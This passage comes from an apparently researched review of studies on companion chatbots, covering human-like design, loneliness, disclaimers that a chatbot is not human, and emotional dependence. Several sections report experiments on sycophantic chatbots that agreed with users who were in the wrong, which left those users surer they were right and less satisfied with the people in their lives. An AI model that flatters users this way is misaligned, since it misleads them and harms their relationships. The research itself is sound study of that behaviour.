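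Each change alone made the chatbot seem more human, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Together they added 0.39. People also wrote somewhat more to the most human-like version, and it wrote more back.

Making the chatbot more human-like had little or no effect on trust. In a game with real stakes, participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the amounts were almost exactly the same for the most machine-like and most human-like versions. The experiment was large enough to rule out anything but a small difference. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that human-like design had not changed how competent or intelligent people thought the chatbot was, and they suspect that trust depends more on those judgments.

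The effects differed between countries in ways the averages don't show. Brazilians who used more human-like versions were more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with a human-like presentation but little warmth made people less inclined to do any of these. Each country had only about 100 people per version, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory, so they are weak evidence about Brazil or Japan. They are better evidence that a design that appeals to Americans may not appeal to everyone.

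The study did not measure dependence, and a few minutes of conversation about food was unlikely to produce any. But it gives a reason to doubt the common assumption that people trust a chatbot more when it seems human. Kirk and colleagues found that people formed a stronger bond over a month with a chatbot that acted fond of them. Giving a chatbot a name and an emoji has not yet been shown to have that effect.

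### Agreement without the human touch

A chatbot that acts fond of people probably also agrees with them. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training language models to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic, especially when users revealed that they were vulnerable. So when people bond more strongly with a warm chatbot, the cause could be the agreement that came with the warmth.

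In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how common such agreement is. They gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

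In one experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a sycophantic chatbot and half got one that did not automatically take their side. Compared with the other group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were about one point surer on a seven-point scale that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more and were more willing to go back to it with a similar problem.

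Another experiment, with 804 people, used written scenarios and also varied the chatbot's style, showing some readers a human-like reply and others a machine-like one. The effects of sycophancy held in both styles. This suggests that agreement can sway people even when the chatbot doesn't sound human, at least when they are judging someone else's quarrel from a written description.

The paper has "dependence" in its title, but its experiments measured people's willingness to ask a chatbot about another argument, which falls far short of needing it to get through the evening. A single conversation also can't show what happens to the people in a user's life once a flattering chatbot is always available.

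Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied 1,364 people over three weeks. One group had no chatbot, and the others discussed personal dilemmas with one in 12 sessions. One version of the chatbot affirmed their views, a neutral one set out several perspectives without taking sides, and a third challenged them. All three versions ran on the same model with the same instructions about tone, formatting and conversational style, which makes this the cleanest attempt so far to vary only how much a chatbot agrees with people.

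The researchers chose topics where flattery could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they spent no less time with other people.

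Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the drop in satisfaction to people comparing the humans in their lives with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt better understood by those humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. For example, a woman's sister may usually need half an hour and a few wrong guesses to see why a row with their mother hurt. After three weeks with a chatbot that seems to see it at once, the woman may find her sister slow, even though her sister hasn't changed. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction, which is consistent with this explanation.

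The researchers also tested another explanation, that the chatbot criticized the other people in these stories and so made users think worse of them. Among 1,099 other participants, one sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more or see less of their point of view. This is slightly at odds with Cheng and colleagues' finding that their own sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to make amends. Both results may be right if a person can feel more justified without becoming more hostile.

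The effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the social satisfaction result was exploratory. The effects did not depend on the strength of a participant's social ties. This is some evidence against the idea that flattery affects only lonely people's lives, but we can't draw conclusions from it about people in a crisis.

Agreement seems to make a chatbot feel more like somebody who cares, even when the tone instructions stay the same. In another of the studies, people rated the sycophantic chatbot well above the neutral one on emotional support, meaning understanding and care. In a third, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best.

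Agreement and friendliness don't always reinforce each other, however. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, gave 224 people chatbots that were either complimentary or neutral, and that either shifted their position to match the user's or kept their own. People found a complimentary chatbot less authentic and trusted it less when it shifted, but they trusted a neutral one more. They may have taken the neutral chatbot's agreement as an independent opinion and the complimentary one's as an attempt to please them.

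These experiments show that agreement alone can draw people towards a chatbot, but they don't rule out an added effect of human-likeness, because each of the long trials varied only one of the two. To test for that effect, researchers would have to vary both in the same trial over several weeks, giving some people a warm chatbot that argued with them and others a cold one that always agreed, and then measure emotional dependence.

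### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

If a human-like presentation strengthens people's bond with a chatbot, making it seem less human might weaken that bond. The easiest way to do this is to show a message saying that the chatbot is not a person. By February 2026, New York and California were among the places requiring regular reminders, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. California's law is Senate Bill 243 of 2025, on companion chatbots. The reasoning is that people who keep in mind that a chatbot can't feel will be less likely to grow close to it or depend on it.

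That UW-Milwaukee release describes an opinion paper by researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who think the reasoning is wrong. They begin by arguing that users already know the chatbot is an AI. They had earlier studied people who formed lasting friendships and romances with Replika, an app openly advertised as AI, and those users fully understood what it was.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a political persuasion experiment in which labelling the chatbot made little difference to whether people recognised it as an AI. Of the 509 people who talked to an unlabelled chatbot, 98% correctly said afterwards that it was an AI chatbot, compared with 99% of those who talked to a labelled one. Yet 29.5% of the people who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

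Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminding people that a chatbot is not human could strengthen their bond with it. People confide in a chatbot partly because it is not human and so won't tease them or tell the whole school. Confiding in anyone tends to increase closeness, so a teenager who sees a reminder might confide more and feel closer to the chatbot.

This argument is in tension with the claim that users already know they are talking to a chatbot. If the reminder tells a teenager nothing new, it is hard to see why it would make her disclose more. It could do so by bringing a known fact to mind at the right moment, but the same fact could also weaken her feelings for the chatbot, and experiments would have to show which effect is stronger. In the steering trial, people felt comfortable disclosing personal things to every version, even the coldest, but slightly more so to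 the warmer ones. Seeming less human did not make people more open in that trial, though this is only a hint, because a cold manner is not the same thing as a reminder.

The more serious worry is that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot could distress them. Such a reminder may not help someone who talks to a chatbot because she has nobody else. The researchers cite work on a "bittersweet" experience in which users take comfort from a chatbot but are saddened by knowing what it is. At the extreme, they fear that a vulnerable person who is told that the companion is not part of this reality might think of leaving this reality to join it. They cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed a similar wish.

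One such message can't show how often reminders would have this effect, or that a reminder played any part in that death. In an interview with Kokal (2026) for *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, Laestadius says that some Replika users described feeling suicidal after the chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion. This is only indirect evidence about reminders, because a companion that suddenly turns strange is more upsetting than a line of text at the top of the screen. It does count against having a chatbot abruptly break character while someone is in distress.

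There is still a case for reminders, and an expert panel of the American Psychological Association has advised developers to build them in. One reason is that, as Laestadius herself says, people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot pushed people towards believing that AI is conscious. A reminder about whether AI is conscious, rather than about the fact that the user is talking to software, would at least address a belief that changes with use. Nobody in this dispute defends deception, and Laestadius wants a ban on chatbots that lie about what they are.

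AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes the effect, according to the title of an earlier paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. Feeling heard is close to what drew people to the sycophantic chatbot, so a label might make it somewhat less appealing. It might equally take comfort from people who need it.

In the study that comes closest to a direct test, *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 two conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose classmates had ignored her ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot said it cared and would always be there to listen. In the other, it mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings and described what students tend to find upsetting. In both, it encouraged the pupil to raise the matter with her group.

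The adolescents rated the second chatbot as less emotionally close (2.83 out of 5, compared with 3.62), less human-like and slightly less trustworthy. They also rated it as less helpful (3.88, compared with 4.29), but this difference was not statistically significant. A chatbot can apparently tell users it is a machine without becoming much less useful.

But the second chatbot was also cooler in tone, so the reminder may have contributed little or nothing to the result. The adolescents were also judging a stranger's conversation, so they had no attachment of their own for a reminder to weaken. The study gives stronger evidence about who would resist the change. Two-thirds of the adolescents who gave a preference chose the affectionate chatbot, and only 14% chose the plainer one. Those who preferred the affectionate one had worse family relationships than the rest, and more stress and anxiety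 than those who preferred the plainer one. If reminders work by making a chatbot less appealing, the young people with the least support elsewhere would lose the most, which could be the protection that lawmakers intended or the harm that Laestadius fears.

A proper test would send reminders to some regular users of a companion chatbot but not others, vary the wording and timing, and track each group's dependence and distress. Campos-Castillo and Laestadius want research on these points, according to Campos-Castillo's university (Michigan State University, 2026). Universities would struggle to get ethical approval for trials on people in emotional crisis, and Laestadius told Kokal that the chatbot companies hold the data that could answer the question. Until the companies share it, both the laws on reminders and the case against them rest on plausible guesses.

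The experiments differ in what they varied as much as in what they found:

| Experiment | What researchers varied | What they measured | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; topic | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | Slightly less dependence with voice, at equal daily use |
| Kirk and colleagues | Strength of relationship-seeking | Markers of attachment, wellbeing | Attachment rose, most at a moderate setting; wellbeing did not change |
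| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Human-like presentation and sociability | Engagement, trust | Engagement rose; trust did not, overall |
| Cheng and colleagues | Agreement | Views of a conflict, willingness to return | People felt more in the right and more willing to return |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreement, with the same tone instructions | Choice of adviser, satisfaction with social life | The chatbot gained on friends and family; satisfaction fell |
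| Kim and colleagues | A reminder together with a cooler tone | Ratings of closeness and helpfulness | Closeness fell; helpfulness showed no clear change |

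## Experiments that assign people to use a chatbot or give it up

In most of the trials described so far, researchers gave everyone a chatbot and varied what it was like. These trials can show that one version creates a stronger bond than another, but not what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. To find that out, researchers have to assign some people to use a chatbot and others to do a different activity, or assign people who already use AI to give it up.

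### Relief that does not add up

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a human stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale among people who chatted with the companion, and by about the same among those who chatted with a stranger. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became 5 points lonelier.

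The companion and stranger groups had similar results, but with only 54 and 46 people respectively in the final analysis, the study could not rule out a sizeable difference. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, though the results held when they added back the people who got one confusing question wrong.

In a week-long version, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. An average session lowered loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7, but people came back each day nearly as lonely as before. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, perhaps because a daily question about one's feelings can itself seem caring. De Freitas has since described the relief as acute rather than durable.

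In a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC), the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and their colleagues assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, text a chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence a day about their lives. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after journaling, but that only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

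This result doesn't contradict the tie that De Freitas and colleagues found. They measured loneliness right after a single conversation with a stranger the participant would probably never meet, whereas Li's students were on the same campus and could become friends.

The human pairs also had a head start. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that they met briefly in person before they began texting, and that most of the students were not very lonely to begin with. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks companions could still help people with fewer chances to meet anyone, such as isolated older adults. De Freitas raises another doubt, about whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. It did, according to Li in Hepburn's interview *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*

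Sam failed even though an automated analysis of the conversations found that it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. The analysis also found that students expressed less empathy to Sam than to each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. If she is right, a companion that asked for comfort might relieve loneliness better than Sam did, but De Freitas's theory of caregiving implies that it would also be harder to leave.

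The longest of these trials found no overall benefit or harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 who finished showed no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, in social health (satisfaction with one's friendships, family and place in a community) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company than the word-game players after one and two weeks, but not after three.

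With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed any effect much smaller than half a standard deviation. Most effects in longer chatbot trials are smaller than that, so the result is better evidence against a large average harm than against a modest one.

### Seeing someone in the chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano suspected that people differed in ways the average did not show. The more participants wanted company on the first day, the more human qualities they later attributed to Replika (a correlation of 0.40), whereas loneliness had almost no correlation with attributing such qualities (0.03). Participants who anthropomorphised Replika more also reported larger effects on their relationships with friends and family (0.52), usually for the better.

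The researchers combined these findings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things a third accounts for. Anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting social effects. The researchers propose that people who see a mind in a chatbot apply the same mental habits to it that they use with people, and carry those habits back into their human relationships.

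The trial can't prove this, though it may be true. It randomly assigned people to use Replika or play word games, but it did not randomly assign who wanted company or who saw the chatbot as a person. Someone who feels everything intensely might want company, find Replika lifelike and say that it had changed her friendships, without any one of these causing another. Believing that Replika had improved a relationship could also lead someone to see it as a person. A shy man might rehearse a dinner with his sister using Replika, credit it when the dinner goes well, and only then begin to think of it as somebody.

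There are two other reasons for caution. First, people who attributed human qualities to the word games also reported larger social effects from them, so part of the pattern may come from a tendency to give strong answers. However, the full chain from wanting company to reporting social effects appeared only with Replika. Second, anthropomorphism had no significant relationship with scores on the social health questionnaire. It predicted how much people thought the chatbot had affected their social lives, which may differ from the actual effect.

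Assigning human-likeness at random avoids this problem, and De Freitas and colleagues came close to doing so in another of their experiments. They had 1,381 people talk for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots built on the same model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion called Jessie and by 2.1 with a formal, task-focused assistant. It did not fall with a chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People also felt more heard by Jessie (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25).

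Jessie had a name, a friendlier manner and more empathy, so the experiment can't show which of these gave the comfort. Still, Jessie's warmth resembles the warmth that strengthened attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so making chatbots colder to reduce dependence might also make them less comforting.

### After the payments stop

Guingrich and Graziano paid participants a bonus of up to $10 a week for taking part every day. Near-perfect attendance during the trial is therefore weak evidence of how much they wanted to talk to Replika, and the bonus makes any compulsion to do so hard to detect.

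People's behavior afterwards is more informative. Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept playing for at least a while, compared with 22% of the Replika users. Twenty-six people were still playing and six were still chatting. Li's team saw a similar pattern when it left its chat rooms open for an extra week. A third of the human pairs kept texting, but only 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the journal writers came back.

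For the average person assigned to one, then, a companion chatbot isn't especially habit-forming. But most of these participants had not sought out a companion, and dependence may affect only a few of the people who do. Continued use also doesn't necessarily mean dependence. Six people were still using Replika, but the follow-up didn't distinguish between a user who would barely notice missing a day and one who couldn't sleep without it.

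### Two weeks without AI

Studying people who have used AI for years can show more about how it has changed their lives. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

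Few of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for company. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Yet the people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also saw people in person more often and felt better supported. The difference in time spent socialising was not significant on average, but it widened over time. Working time did not change detectably.

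Small requests may be part of the explanation. Participants described asking relatives for recipes and working through ideas with colleagues when they would otherwise have asked AI, and these exchanges can lead to conversations about other things. However, only 7.7% of the written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42.3% described little or no change in social life.

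The effect was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account longer, but it did not vary with how many hours a day they used it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people build AI into their routines over time, so removing it changes more. For example, two people might each use ChatGPT for an hour a day, but one started last month and still asks her colleagues most of her questions, while the other stopped asking his three years ago. Although their daily use is the same, losing ChatGPT would change little about whom she talks to, but would send him back to people he had stopped consulting.

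Other explanations are possible. The researchers randomly assigned abstinence but not account age, and people who signed up early may differ from later users in their jobs or temperament. Participants estimated their own daily hours, and errors in those estimates could hide a real relationship. The result fits the possibility that loneliness led to heavier use in the MIT trial by Fang and colleagues, which found that heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness.

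Participants knew which group they were in, and those who had heard that screens are isolating could have guessed what the study was about. Two weeks after the trial, the group that had given up AI for longer was still less lonely, by 0.16 of a standard deviation, and reported using AI less. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, recorded use did not differ significantly between the groups. The benefit could have outlasted the abstinence because participants had renewed friendships, or because they still had the impression that the break had been good for them.

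Dropouts add some uncertainty. In the two-week group, where participants could earn an $80 bonus for compliance, 86% completed the trial's final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, where the bonus was $5.71. The researchers got similar estimates after adjusting for dropout.

The study provides less evidence about emotional dependence than about whether AI displaces time with other people. Two weeks without AI had no detectable effect on participants' emotional state, which suggests that most of them did not need it to manage their feelings. But the researchers accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so anyone who felt unable to go two weeks without a chatbot would probably have refused.

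### Where people turn next

Joan began by using a chatbot for emails and ended up asking it about her marriage. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is common. They say people come across emotional support by accident while using AI for something else, find it better than they expected, and become more inclined to seek it from AI and less inclined to seek it from people. They call this path dependence, meaning that earlier experiences influence later choices.

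The paper makes a policy argument and reports no new experiment. Its most direct evidence comes from the MIT trial, which asked participants at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal matters with a person or with an AI. Among those assigned to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT every day, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to choose their topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned impersonal topics.

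The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the difference between topics supports the claim that confiding in a chatbot makes people more willing to confide in one again. It is much weaker evidence that people become more willing by accident. The researchers had told the participants whose preferences changed most to have personal conversations, and those whose chats most resembled everyday tasks barely changed their preferences. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and a change in stated preference does not show that people call their friends less often.

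In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to share it with a human or an AI. They then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of that choice, for a five-minute text conversation, and told them whether the partner was a human or an AI. The human partners were other participants, and both kinds of partner had the same instructions to be supportive. The analysis covered 944 people, some of whom talked to ChatGPT and others to Claude.

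People rated AI support higher than human support only if they had chosen AI. But talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whether or not they had wanted to talk to one. Those who would have preferred a person may have expected the chatbot to be worse than it was.

This is good evidence that mere exposure can shift preferences, at least for a few minutes. But the human alternative was a stranger on a crowdsourcing site, and a shift away from strangers is less worrying than one away from family. The finding about choice also matters for the other trials. Li's students did not choose to use Sam, and people who seek out a companion may get more comfort from it than people who are assigned one.

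### Better tonight, worse by spring

Long studies of users have less encouraging results than the 15-minute experiments. In a 12-month panel study described by 404 Media, heavier chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted heavier use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links greater engagement with chatbots to less in-person contact, and through that to lower wellbeing. Neither study assigned anyone to use a chatbot, so neither establishes that chatbots caused the loneliness or lower wellbeing. The results are also compatible with users getting real relief from every session.

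Suppose a man's loneliness drops by six points whenever he talks to his companion chatbot, then returns to its usual level by morning. Because he no longer phones a friend in the evenings, that usual level rises by half a point a week. After twelve weeks it is six points higher, so he is as lonely right after a chat as he was before one at the start. A researcher who compared his loneliness before and after each session would still record a benefit every time.

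He would have little reason to suspect the chatbot, because the relief comes within minutes while the friendship fades over months, and the friend could as easily be at fault. If the path-dependence results hold outside the laboratory, each good session also makes another more likely. Li compares a chatbot to a painkiller, which treats a symptom without removing its cause.

Separate trials have tested parts of the idea that comfort from a chatbot can lead to loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues found that chatting brought relief but that the relief did not build up over time, and Zhao and colleagues found that people had more human contact when AI was taken away. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' sense of being understood by the chatbot fell by 1.7 points a week, while their sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.9. No experiment has followed the same people from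 their first comforting chat to a lonelier life, and many users may never become lonelier, for example if they use the chatbot at night and still phone a friend the next day.

### What a trial of dependence would need

Dependence takes time to develop, and none of these trials assigned chatbot use for longer than four weeks. Kirk and colleagues' data suggest that a month is too short for even milder effects to develop fully. The gap in reliance between people who discussed emotional topics and those who discussed politics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and may still have been growing when the trial ended.

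A better trial would run for six months to a year and include a group without a chatbot, and ideally one that gets regular human contact. After the first few weeks, the researchers would stop paying people to chat and let them use the chatbot as much as they liked. They would measure loneliness at random times of day, since a score taken right after a session mostly reflects that session. They would also ask whether people had tried to cut down and failed, and whether they kept using the chatbot even though it made them lose sleep or friends.

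Near the end of an experiment, researchers could take the chatbot away from a randomly chosen half of its users for two weeks. Distress that interfered with daily life, or repeated failures to stay away by people who wanted to, would be stronger signs of dependence than sadness on the last day.

Small samples are another obstacle. If 2% of users became dependent within a year, a group the size of Guingrich and Graziano's would contain only one or two of them. If a plain chatbot made 1% of its users dependent and a human-like one made 2%, a trial testing the effect of human-like design would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

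Such a trial would also need rules for withdrawing anyone who was being harmed, which would remove some of the cases the trial was meant to study. Assigning existing companion users to a less human-like version, or to a break, would raise fewer ethical problems than trying to create dependence in new users, and it would include people who had chosen a companion for themselves.

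## Surveys and studies that follow users over time

Surveys can reach people whom short trials miss, such as someone who has talked to the same character every night for two years. But she chose to use the chatbot rather than being assigned to it by researchers. If she is lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made her lonely, loneliness may have led her to the chatbot, or something else, such as a divorce, may have led to both. Surveying the same people again months later helps to separate the first two explanations but does much less to rule out the third.

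### Companionship on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats. The researchers measured well-being with six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

The share of people who used the app for company depended on how the researchers measured it. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbots. Of those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. The last figure includes role-play, so someone writing a romance story could count.

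On all three measures, people who used the chatbots for companionship had lower well-being. The coefficient was −0.48 for those who gave companionship as their main reason, −0.32 when the researchers relied on people's descriptions, and −0.27 when they relied on the chats. For comparison, the difference between single people and people with partners in the first analysis was −0.47.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the link was stronger among people who used the chatbots more intensively. Among people who mainly wanted something other than company, more intensive use went with higher well-being (0.30). Among those who mainly wanted company, well-being barely varied with intensity (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The gap between the groups was therefore wider among heavy users because those who wanted something else scored higher, not because those who wanted company scored lower.

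By contrast, among people who mainly wanted company, those more willing to confide in the chatbot had lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Neither this pattern nor the previous one was significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions, so both are less certain than the basic finding.

Of the donated chats with a high level of disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in that state would probably have reported low well-being with or without a chatbot, which may be one reason why people who confide more seem worse off. The title of Stanford HAI's news item on the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests that the chatbot does the harm, but a single survey can't establish that.

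The survey by Zhang and colleagues offers little evidence that companion chatbots make up for missing friends. People with fewer close ties had lower well-being and were slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for company. The gap in well-being was about the same size whether or not they used the chatbots for companionship, and there was enough data to rule out all but a small difference.

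### Seven kinds of user

Time spent with a companion chatbot is only weakly related to loneliness. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 people who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. The correlation between session length and loneliness was 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Frequency of use was not significantly related to loneliness.

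Once the researchers controlled for personality and social life, session length no longer predicted loneliness either. The strongest predictors were neuroticism (0.36), which is a tendency towards worry and low mood, and the number of social ties (−0.32), with more ties predicting less loneliness. Problematic use was more weakly linked to loneliness (0.17).

The researchers then used an algorithm to group people who had given similar answers, and named the seven groups it produced:

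| Profile | Share of users | Chatbot use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23.0% | Average | Low |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18.3% | High | Below average |
| Lonely light users | 14.6% | Average | High |
| Lonely moderate users | 13.6% | Average | High |
| AI-wary light users | 11.9% | Low to average | Low |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 10.9% | Average frequency, short sessions | High |
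| Disengaged light users | 7.7% | Minimal | Average |

The fulfilled dependent users and the lonely moderate users had the highest scores for problematic use, with no significant difference between them. But the first group had adequate social lives and reported that the chatbot had helped them socially, while the second group socialised little and preferred chatbots to humans. Screening for problematic use alone would not distinguish the two groups.

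The profiles are not clearly separated. A standard check compares how close each person is to their own profile and to the nearest other one, and gives a score from −1 to 1. The average here was −0.04, so a typical participant fitted another profile about as well as their own. The survey also can't show whether people move between profiles. A fulfilled dependent user might be lonely two years later, or might have been lonelier before using the app.

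Loneliness is also different from having no friends. In the Gallup survey of young people that Gault reported, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. A third had used AI as a companion, and even if that group included everyone without a strong friendship, those people would make up only about a fifth of it. Most young people who turn to AI for company therefore have a close friend, so they aren't simply lacking somebody to talk to.

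### Fear of being left

People with attachment anxiety worry persistently that those close to them will leave or stop caring, so a chatbot that always answers might suit them particularly well. Heng and Zhang (2025), in *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 504 Chinese adults with an average age of 22.5. Attachment anxiety correlated with problematic use, such as trying and failing to cut down, at 0.475.

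The researchers also used statements such as "I think AI is alive" to measure anthropomorphic tendency, which is how readily a person attributes human qualities to things. After they accounted for people's emotional attachment to the chatbot, attachment anxiety predicted problematic use only among those with a strong anthropomorphic tendency (0.171, compared with 0.006 among those with a weak one).

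Petrova (2025), in *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, reports the researchers' suggestion that developers offer less human-like versions of their chatbots to users at higher risk. The survey supports this only indirectly, because it measured a habit of the user rather than a feature of the product, and users may keep the habit even if the product is redesigned.

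For *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 Chinese adults recruited from online communities for users of AI companions. People who found their companion more human-like tended to be more dependent on it, with a correlation of 0.561. Loneliness was more weakly correlated with dependence, at 0.194.

The first of those figures is probably too high, because the two questionnaires overlap. One of the six statements about dependence is that the companion "really understands me as a person". The statements about human-likeness include that it understands subtle meanings, responds appropriately to emotions and seems truly to care. A user who feels well understood will agree with all of these, even if she could easily stop using the app. The other statements about dependence, such as feeling irritable without the companion,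 are better evidence, but the researchers combined all six into one score.

The same data also suggest that attachment anxiety may matter less than Heng and Zhang found. An estimate that corrects for imprecise measurement put its link with dependence at 0.205, less than half their correlation. The samples may explain the difference. Most people in a community of companion users are presumably already fond of a chatbot, so anxiety may distinguish them less than it does young adults in general.

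The title of the paper by Liu, Shih and colleagues refers to another finding, that loneliness strengthens the link between dependence and having psychological needs met by the companion. This is weak evidence for a general claim about lonely people. The effect held in the full sample, but it was not significant among the 583 people who used one of the five companion platforms named in the survey, and it was much stronger among the 83 who chose "other".

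Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Loneliness and problematic use of conversational artificial intelligence among college students*, analysed a survey of 400 undergraduates on the theory that loneliness leads to social anxiety, which weakens self-control, which leads to problematic use. This sequence is plausible, but the students answered all the questions at one time, and the same answers could fit a student whose late nights with a chatbot weakened his self-control and then damaged his social life.

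### Asking the same people again

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months to find out whether loneliness or turning to AI for companionship comes first.

The usual tool for such data is a cross-lagged model, which uses people's answers in one survey to predict their answers in the next. Suppose researchers score loneliness from 0 to 10, ask how many hours a week people chat, and find that these two equations fit their data best:

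- Loneliness in May = 2 + 0.6 × loneliness in January + 0.1 × hours in January
- Hours in May = 0.5 + 0.7 × hours in January + 0.2 × loneliness in January

Ana and Ben both score 5 for loneliness in January, but Ana chats for one hour a week and Ben for six. The first equation predicts that Ana will score 5.1 in May and Ben 5.6. They began equally lonely, so the half-point difference between the predictions comes from Ben's five extra hours.

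The second equation tests the opposite direction, from loneliness to later chatbot use. If two people both chat for two hours a week in January, and one has a loneliness score of 3 and the other a score of 8, their predicted chat times in May are 2.5 and 3.5 hours a week. The 0.1 and the 0.2 are the cross-lagged coefficients. If both are above zero, loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other.

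Suppose Ben chats so much in January because evenings with his wife have become tense. She moves out in March, and by May he is lonelier. His failing marriage caused both the chatting and the loneliness, but in the model his loneliness still counts as an effect of the chatbot. If enough heavy users were like Ben, the coefficient would be 0.1 even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

Folk and Dunn partly guarded against this problem by tracking major life events such as break-ups and moves, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). This method would record Ben's wife leaving, but it might miss a marriage that grew distant over two years.

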